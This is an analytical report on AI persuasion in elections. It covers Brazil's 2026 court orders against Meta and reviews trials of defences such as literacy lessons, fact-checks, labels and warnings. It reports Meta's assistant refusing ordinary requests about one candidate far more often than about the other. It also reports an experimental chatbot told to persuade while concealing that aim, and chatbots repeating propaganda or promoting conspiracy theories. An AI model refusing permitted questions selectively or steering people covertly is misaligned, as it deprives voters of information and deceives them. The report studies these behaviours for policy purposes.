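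Even a quick court order can come too late. On the Friday before São Paulo's 2024 mayoral election, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a forged medical report that accused a rival, Guilherme Boulos, of using cocaine. A judge ordered it removed on Saturday, but it had already spread widely, and people voted on Sunday. Boulos still reached the runoff, and Marçal was eliminated. The forgery was an ordinary fake document, so a rule about AI would have made no difference.

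Nobody has compared how far fakes spread in Brazil with how far they would have spread without the court, but researchers could start with data that platforms must record. For falsehoods about the electoral process only, the 2024 rules require platforms to record how much engagement a post had when it was removed, and to make those figures available in a public database of rulings. The figures could show whether platforms usually removed these posts before or after most people had seen them.

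### What the court found out about Meta's assistant

In the most revealing case of 2026, Lula's coalition complained that Meta was restricting the coalition's content and neglecting its own duties on advertising, fake profiles and AI. The full court ratified 17 orders that applied until the end of the runoff. Meta had to restore paid promotion it had failed to deliver, investigate 255 suspicious profiles, check the labels on 1,204 posts and make its assistant, Meta AI, treat both candidates alike.

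The judge in charge, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, assessed Meta's compliance in the TSE's *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000*. Meta's own data showed that before the correction its assistant had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other. The judge didn't specify in his summary which candidate had the higher refusal rate.

Election authorities elsewhere lack this kind of evidence. An outside audit might have caught a gap this large, but only the company could count real requests, and it produced the count because a court had the power to demand it.

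The gap's effect on voters is much harder to determine. A refusal can deprive people of a candidate's proposals or spare the candidate a list of scandals. Bellizze found no proof that Meta had intended to favour anyone, and said that this type of fast procedure leaves no room for expert examination. The court had to judge Meta's algorithm from documents Meta supplied, some of which were in a foreign language or gave only aggregate figures.

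Bellizze concluded that Meta had obeyed several orders late and others only in part, and proposed a fine of 7.5 million reais. Meta takes in that much revenue within minutes. Brazilian courts can also take the more drastic step of suspending a platform. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended X nationwide for more than five weeks, including the day of the first round of municipal elections, because the company had defied its orders. Few companies would risk losing a market of that size, but a suspension also silences millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

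### A result the loser rejected

Flávio Bolsonaro led the first round on 4 October with about 47% to Lula's 45%. Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79% to 48.21%, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). The court published almost complete results that night. Bolsonaro said it was "impossible" to recognise them and called for the election to be annulled.

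The complaint concerned voting hours and had nothing to do with AI. PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026) describes chaos at some polling places after a last-minute decision to extend voting by two hours. The extension applied where machines were still open, and Flávio Bolsonaro argued that it treated voters unequally, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). Cristiano Zanin, the justice who ordered the extension, had been Lula's defence lawyer before Lula appointed him to the Supreme Court.

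Lula's lead was 4.4 million votes, so the extra voting would have had to favour him by at least that many to change the winner, which seems very unlikely. Members of the TSE thought so too, and Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) reported their opinion the next morning, when Bolsonaro had announced the request but not filed it. They were probably right, but judges make the court look partial when they let reporters know how a case will end before it is filed.

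Bolsonaro then dropped the annulment request because of legal obstacles. Correio do Povo's *Flávio Bolsonaro desiste de pedir anulação da eleição* reports that he would try to have Lula's ticket struck down instead. He was still challenging the result through the courts, which is a better sign than January 2023, but the TSE had failed to get the loser to accept it.

### Does strong enforcement cost the court its legitimacy?

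The court's defenders stress that false material can do damage before a slower institution has chosen a judge. Coutinho (2026), in *TSE aposta em cooperação com plataformas e restrições a conteúdo sintético*, reports that Floriano de Azevedo Marques, a member of the TSE, favours preventive measures because generative AI has made the court's work harder. The strongest support for this view is the Meta case, in which the court uncovered unequal treatment and ordered a correction before the runoff was over. The case is weaker evidence that the court protected the vote, since nobody knows whether the correction affected anyone's choice.

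Critics reply that the court's removal orders weaken the trust it needs on election night. Every order gives one side a grievance, and those who receive one can appeal only to the judges who wrote the rule or to the Supreme Court, several of whom sit on both courts. On 3 August the TSE (2026) also signed an agreement on AI with the federal government's legal office while the president was running for re-election. The agreement may have been harmless, but the court could have waited until after the vote.

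The polling does not establish the claim that half the country regards the court as a political party. In an AtlasIntel survey taken around the January 2023 attack, about 40% of Brazilians said Lula had not really won more votes than Jair Bolsonaro. Most of them had presumably voted for Bolsonaro, but the question was about the election result, not the TSE's rulings on speech. The OECD found that 45% of Brazilians trust the courts, but that figure covers all courts and doesn't separate the two political camps. A vote for Flávio Bolsonaro in 2026 doesn't necessarily mean that the voter rejects the court.

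The cause of the distrust is also disputed. Jair Bolsonaro was attacking the voting machines well before the court had any rules on AI, and trust in elections may depend mostly on who wins, as it seems to in the United States. Brazilians who heard for years that the machines were rigged might distrust the TSE even if it had never removed a post. The takedowns probably increased the distrust by giving critics examples to cite, but measuring how much would require surveying the same voters before and after a controversial ruling.

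The court's membership doesn't fit the accusation well. Jair Bolsonaro appointed Kassio Nunes Marques to the Supreme Court, and in 2023 Nunes Marques voted against barring him from office. Nunes Marques also drafted the 2026 AI rules and was president of the TSE by August. If the court he leads rejects Flávio Bolsonaro's challenge to Lula's victory, the decision will be harder to dismiss as biased toward Lula.

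## What trials and comparisons show about protective policies

Brazil's electoral court restricted what AI assistants may tell voters about candidates before anyone had tested whether such a rule protects voters. Governments usually make disinformation policy without such tests, because elections take place before the research is done. But researchers have tested several other measures in randomized trials. These trials choose by chance who gets the measure, so a later difference between the groups should come from the measure itself.

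Most of these trials were designed for older kinds of falsehood. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* describes the usual method, in which people rate the accuracy of true and false headlines, typically laid out like Facebook posts. This method is a fair test of whether someone would fall for a planted story, but not of whether they could resist a chatbot that argues from accurate facts. Only a few trials, mostly from 2026, have tested a defence against AI persuasion.

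### Media literacy

In April 2017 Facebook gave users in 14 countries a list of tips for spotting false news, such as being sceptical of shocking headlines. The tips were meant to be simple rules people could apply while scrolling, without research. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020), in *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, tested them on a nationally representative sample of Americans.

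| Headlines that people rated as accurate | Without tips | With tips |
|---|---|---|
| False, straight away | 32% | 24% |
| Mainstream, straight away | 57% | 55% |
| **Gap** | **25 points** | **31 points** |
| False, about three weeks later | 33% | 29% |
| Mainstream, about three weeks later | 59% | 57% |
| **Gap** | **26 points** | **28 points** |

The tips widened the gap between belief in true and false news by about six points at first and by two points three weeks later, but had no measurable effect on how often people visited false news sites. About a third of the Americans who received the tips couldn't answer questions about them afterwards, so tips like these also need to hold people's attention.

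The same researchers tested a version in India. It helped a highly educated online sample at first, but the benefit had disappeared by the second survey. In face-to-face interviews in a largely rural part of northern India, where far fewer people used social media, it had no effect.

Before India's 2019 election, Sumitra Badrinathan arranged for about half of 1,224 people in the state of Bihar to get an hour of media literacy training at home. On average, those trained became no better at identifying false stories. Among them, supporters of the governing party became worse at recognizing falsehoods that favoured their own side.

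Badrinathan and another team later got much better results with children in Bihar. In a trial with about 13,500 students in 583 villages, they randomly assigned villages to a four-month classroom course. The students became better at telling true health information from false. They were still better at it four months after the course, and the benefit extended to political stories and to their parents. This is stronger evidence for teaching media literacy in schools than any available from Finland. It doesn't show why the results were better than in the earlier trial, because the students were children instead of adults, had many more lessons and began with a less partisan subject.

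Media literacy tips can also make people doubt accurate news. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that tips made American adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. A trial in Hungary under Orbán treated participants as the expert in their family who could help relatives spot false news. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* reports that they believed political fake news less four weeks later, while their ratings of real news didn't change. The effect was small (0.27 standard deviations), but it suggests that media literacy can help where the government controls most of the media.

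None of these trials involved a persuasive chatbot. Someone who has learned to distrust a shocking headline has no obvious reason to distrust a calm 300-word answer with statistics in it.

### Prebunking and accuracy prompts

Prebunking shows people a weakened example of a trick before they meet the real thing, so it is often compared to vaccination. In a field test on YouTube that Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2022, short advertisements explained tricks such as emotional language and false choices. Some viewers got a one-question quiz within a day, and they were about five percentage points more likely to identify the trick in a sample headline than users who hadn't seen the advertisements. The test didn't measure whether viewers believed or shared fewer falsehoods.

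Results from games are more doubtful. In *Bad News*, players take the role of someone who spreads disinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that the game improved people's ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. Other experiments have found that the benefits of prebunking fade over weeks as people forget the lesson, although reminders help.

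Accuracy prompts are simple, and they have broader international evidence than any other protective measure. Many people share things without thinking about whether they are true, so researchers first ask them to judge the accuracy of one unrelated headline. In 2023 Arechar and colleagues published a test with 34,286 people in 16 countries, including Brazil, India, Nigeria and the United States. The prompts generally improved the quality of the Covid-19 news that people were willing to share, and so did brief literacy tips.

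Accuracy prompts have a much smaller effect outside surveys. In an experiment with about 33 million Facebook users, advertisements with these prompts reduced the share spreading misinformation by roughly 2.6% among users who had spread it the week before. A platform could still find the prompts worthwhile because they cost little. They are most useful against mass-produced synthetic content, which needs real users to pass it on. They don't address persuasion in private chatbot conversations, since it doesn't depend on users sharing content.

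### Fact-checking

Porter and Wood (2021), in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*, tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and others saw neither. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, with little difference between countries. Most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. Seeing the false claim on its own increased belief by less than 0.07 points, so the fact-checks were mostly correcting false beliefs people already held.

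Fact-checking organisations helped start the project, which gave them an interest in the result. Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021) states that they decided to publish the findings whatever the outcome, and the academics ran the analysis. The project also covered only four countries. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* extended the method to more countries, but only ones that already had fact-checkers. Such trials can't show how well corrections would work where the public has never heard of a fact-checker.

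Corrections can work less well in some countries than in others. *Combatting rumors around the French election* tested articles from CrossCheck, a project in which several newsrooms put their logos on the same fact-check. The articles reduced belief in false rumours much less among French participants than among Americans, presumably because the French had already formed opinions of the politicians concerned. They also reduced it less among Marine Le Pen's voters than among Emmanuel Macron's. The logos, which were supposed to add credibility, didn't seem to help.

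A corrected belief doesn't necessarily change a vote. During the 2016 American campaign, Nyhan and colleagues found that fact-checks of Donald Trump made his supporters' beliefs more accurate without changing how they felt about him. An election authority correcting a false voting date can therefore expect more from fact-checking than a party trying to recover from a smear.

Fact-checkers can't see the claims an AI makes in a private chat, and each user may get a different one. This also limits Taiwan's Cofacts. Published fact-checks can still help indirectly, because AI assistants draw on them when users ask about a known falsehood.

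### Labels and warnings

Many governments want AI content labeled, hoping that people will be more careful with something they know a machine wrote. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Everyone read an AI-written argument for one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some people that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

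The messages moved support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this effect by 0.1 points compared with no label, and the true difference is unlikely to be more than two points in either direction. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people rated the same arguments less persuasive when they carried an AI label. These results are compatible because people can think less of a source and still change their minds.

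*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels on a live chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with the chatbot, which had instructions to persuade them with facts and hide that goal. Only the on-screen information around the chat varied.

| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
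| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label failed because it told people almost nothing new. 98% remembered it, but even without a label, at least 98% knew they were talking to an AI. They hadn't known that the AI was trying to persuade them, and learning this cut its persuasive effect in half. It also made them more critical of the campaign behind the chatbot and more willing to see the campaign punished.

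But this safeguard depends on someone disclosing the chatbot's instructions truthfully. An honest party would lose half of its chatbot's effect by doing so, and a covert operation would disclose nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want binding, auditable disclosures.

A general warning about AI persuasion doesn't depend on the chatbot operator's honesty. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested warnings that companies and others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, such warnings reduced attitude change by an estimated 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear further difference. The warning didn't significantly lower their overall trust in AI.

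The 48% figure is less certain than it looks. Warnings reduced movement by an average of 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved an average of 8.4, which would make the reduction about a quarter. The two averages weight the two experiments differently, so neither percentage is definitive. Both may also understate how much of the real persuasion the warnings blocked, because the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to drift back towards the middle even without persuasion. A warning can't prevent that drift.

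This is the most promising result for a country with a trusted broadcaster or good schools, because these institutions could give the warning without cooperation from AI companies. But participants read the warning just before the conversation. Nobody has yet tested whether a television campaign in August would protect voters in October, or whether people would start ignoring a warning they saw every day. A trial could answer the first question by leaving several weeks between the warning and the chatbot conversation.

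Video is different because viewers often don't know it is fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In one of their three experiments, participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 after a warning that this video was fake, and −0.29 among people who couldn't hear the confession. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's influence, but some people who believed the warning still held the confession against him.

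A general reminder that deepfakes exist worked about as well on the fake video, but it also made people doubt a genuine video confession, lowering its average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49. Such doubt could help a politician who wants to dismiss an authentic recording. The groups had only about 40 people each, and the official was fictional, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

Warnings may also work less well where people distrust whoever issues them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* found that warnings didn't enable people to spot a video's flaws themselves, and suggests that their effectiveness may depend on trust in an outside authority. A warning from Finland's public broadcaster, Yle, would probably convince most Finns, but the same warning from Hungary's public broadcaster under Orbán would have given opposition voters a reason to believe the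 video.

### Europe's rules on transparency

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on labels, and its main transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) explains these duties. Companies that make chatbots must ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose them, and so must those who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest without human review or editorial control. Companies must also label AI output with marks that software can detect.

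Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add those marks. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that companies face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It adds that the EU is still working on common technical standards for the marks.

The trials suggest that the duty to identify chatbots will do little to reduce persuasion, since people already know they are talking to one. The marks could be more useful, because a platform could use them to find thousands of synthetic posts at once, even if readers never notice them. But people who run a downloadable model on their own computers can leave the marks out, and a foreign influence operation has good reason to do so.

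A stronger provision of the act takes effect on 2 December 2027. It treats AI systems intended to influence how people vote as "high-risk" and requires their makers to assess the risks, keep records and allow human oversight. The records could help an election authority find out how many voters a campaign's chatbot reached. Until then, the EU requires a party's chatbot to identify itself as an AI, a disclosure that made no difference in the British trial.

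Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's political advertising law as a better model because it requires advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they targeted people. But the law doesn't cover chatbots, and it led Google and Meta to stop selling political advertisements in the EU, as Hungary's election showed. Strict disclosure rules can therefore cause companies to withdraw a service.

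### Dedicated agencies

Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter foreign influence campaigns and to train other public bodies. It soon had to deal with false claims that Swedish social services were kidnapping Muslim children. Such an agency is meant to connect incidents that ministries, police forces and newsrooms each see only in part. Romania's intelligence services made such connections only after the first round of voting.

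Researchers can easily evaluate parts of an agency's work, for example by testing officials before and after training or checking how quickly and accurately the agency identified a campaign. Its effect on the country is much harder to measure, because no one can observe how Sweden would have fared without it. Sweden also had high trust and strong public broadcasting long before it set up the agency in 2022.

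The experience of Viginum, the French equivalent, shows that exposing a disinformation network can offer only limited protection. Viginum published a detailed report on the Pravda network in February 2024, but chatbots were still repeating the network's false claims in March 2025. Viginum had done its job well, but AI companies hadn't made enough use of its findings.

These agencies also deal only with foreign influence, which protects them from accusations of policing domestic opinion. But a Hungarian agency with the same remit could not have acted on Fidesz's videos, and a government could have used it against journalists, as Orbán's government did with its Sovereignty Protection Office.

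### Using chatbots to correct false beliefs

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand published a trial of a chatbot, later known as DebunkBot, with 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and their reasons for believing it, and the chatbot responded to those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later, which is longer than most other corrections have lasted.

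The average includes people whose beliefs barely changed. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read the transcripts and found that the people most invested in their theory resisted most. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Others rejected its evidence because it came from official sources. Such people may be more common in countries where few trust the government.

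A more basic objection is that a corrective chatbot uses the same power as a deceptive one. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as reject them. In one such study, by Costello and another team, a chatbot that argued for a conspiracy theory moved people about as far as one that argued against it. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information made it much less able to promote the theory. A rule requiring accuracy could therefore favour the truth where one side is wrong, but it would help less in an argument about taxes or immigration, where both sides can find many accurate facts.

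Who runs a corrective chatbot also matters. Both sides might accept one run by an independent broadcaster or a university, but a government that ran one before an election would be campaigning with public money, even if every answer were true. Defences could also undermine each other, since warnings that chatbots may be designed to persuade could make people resist honest corrections. Orchinik and Rand leave that possibility for future research.

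### Rules for platforms and AI companies

Governments can also regulate companies rather than train the public. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law was passed in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and its rules fit social networks much better than private conversations with an AI assistant.

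Giving researchers access to platforms lets them test protective measures, though access alone doesn't protect anyone. During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics change the feeds of tens of thousands of consenting users. Those who got posts in chronological order for three months saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes and polarization didn't measurably change. A rule that changes what people see may therefore have little effect on their political views, at least over one campaign.

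No comparable trial has tested limits on covert political steering. The best evidence is the Brazilian court's order on Meta's assistant, but the order's effect on voters is unknown. The stealth experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that even a perfect ban would prevent only a small shift per person.

Researchers are also working on tools for users. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in AI models. Such a tool could help with a chatbot that flatters or frightens people, but a chatbot that leaves out one side's best facts may show no obvious tactic.

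There is better evidence for limiting how much a campaign's chatbot writes, although it comes from an experiment that wasn't designed to test regulation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, or roughly 30%. Regulators could impose such a limit without judging what is true. But the limit would make chatbots less informative, and campaigns based abroad would ignore it.

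The European Democracy Shield, which the European Commission presented in November 2025, mostly tries to connect existing defences. Its plans include a centre where EU countries can share information about threats and a European network of independent fact-checkers. Better coordination might have helped Romania, but a survey experiment cannot test its effect. The closest alternative would be to compare how long countries take to identify and answer campaigns before and after the centre starts work.

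### Why nobody can randomize a free press

Comparative research suggests that independent media and well-funded public broadcasting may matter more than any list of tips. They also have the weakest experimental evidence, because researchers can't randomly assign countries to have independent or government-controlled media. Researchers can only compare existing countries, and these comparisons have the same problems as those involving Finland.

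In September 2020 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid randomly chosen regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The viewers learned different facts and changed some of their opinions, but most of the changes disappeared after the payments stopped. This shows that a news source can affect its audience, but not what a strong public broadcaster does for a country, because some of the benefit may reach people who never watch it. For instance, politicians may lie less if they expect a reporter to check their claims.

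Accidents of geography can allow closer comparisons. In 1999 only some parts of Russia could receive NTV, the only national television channel independent of the government. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya compared otherwise similar areas and estimated that access to NTV reduced the governing party's vote by about nine percentage points. On the estimates so far, that is far more than any chatbot campaign could plausibly achieve. But Russia in 1999 had new parties, weak party loyalties and few other sources of news, so the same channel would probably matter less in a country with an open internet.

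Researchers could also study the end of federal funding for American public broadcasting, which hit some local stations much harder than others. They could track what people in each area know about local candidates, and whether rumours about vote counts last longer where a station has closed. The comparison would be imperfect because the hardest-hit stations are mostly rural, but it would be better than comparing the United States with Finland.

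### Grading the evidence

In the table, "strong" means randomized trials in several countries mostly agree. "Moderate" means trials exist but are few, small or conflicting, and "weak" means the evidence comes from individual cases or from comparisons without random assignment. The last four columns are the channels through which AI persuasion reaches the public. "Possible" means a measure could plausibly help against a channel, but no study has tested that directly.

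| Policy | Strength of evidence | Countries tested | Open argument by chatbots | Covert steering | Synthetic floods | Material planted for chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short media literacy lessons | Moderate; effects fade, and some trials found none | United States, India, Hungary | Little | Little | Possible | Little |
| School courses in media literacy | Moderate; one large trial | India | Possible | Little | Possible | Possible |
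| Prebunking videos and games | Moderate; conflicting results | Mainly United States and Britain | Little | Little | Possible | Little |
| Accuracy prompts | Strong, but small effects in real use | 16 countries | Little | Little | Possible | Little |
| Fact-checking | Strong for beliefs, weak for votes | Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain, France, United States | Little | Little | Possible | Possible |
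| "AI-generated" labels on text and chatbots | Moderate evidence that they don't reduce persuasion | United States, Britain | Tested: no clear effect | Little | Possible | Little |
| Warnings about a chatbot's persuasive purpose | Moderate; no test of lasting protection | United States, Britain | Tested: reduce the effect by up to half | Possible | Little | Little |
| Warnings on deepfakes | Moderate; small experiments | United States, Britain | Little | Little | Tested on single videos: partial protection | Little |
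| Corrective chatbots | Moderate; mostly conspiracy theories | United States | Possible | Little | Possible | Possible |
| Dedicated agencies | Weak | No trials; cases from Sweden and France | Little | Little | Possible | Possible |
| Audits and data access | Weak | No trials; one court case in Brazil | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Length limits on campaign chatbots | Moderate; one experiment | Britain | Tested: reduced the effect by about 30% | Little | Little | Little |
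| Independent, well-funded media | Weak to moderate; comparisons and natural experiments | Several, mostly wealthy democracies | Possible | Little | Possible | Possible |
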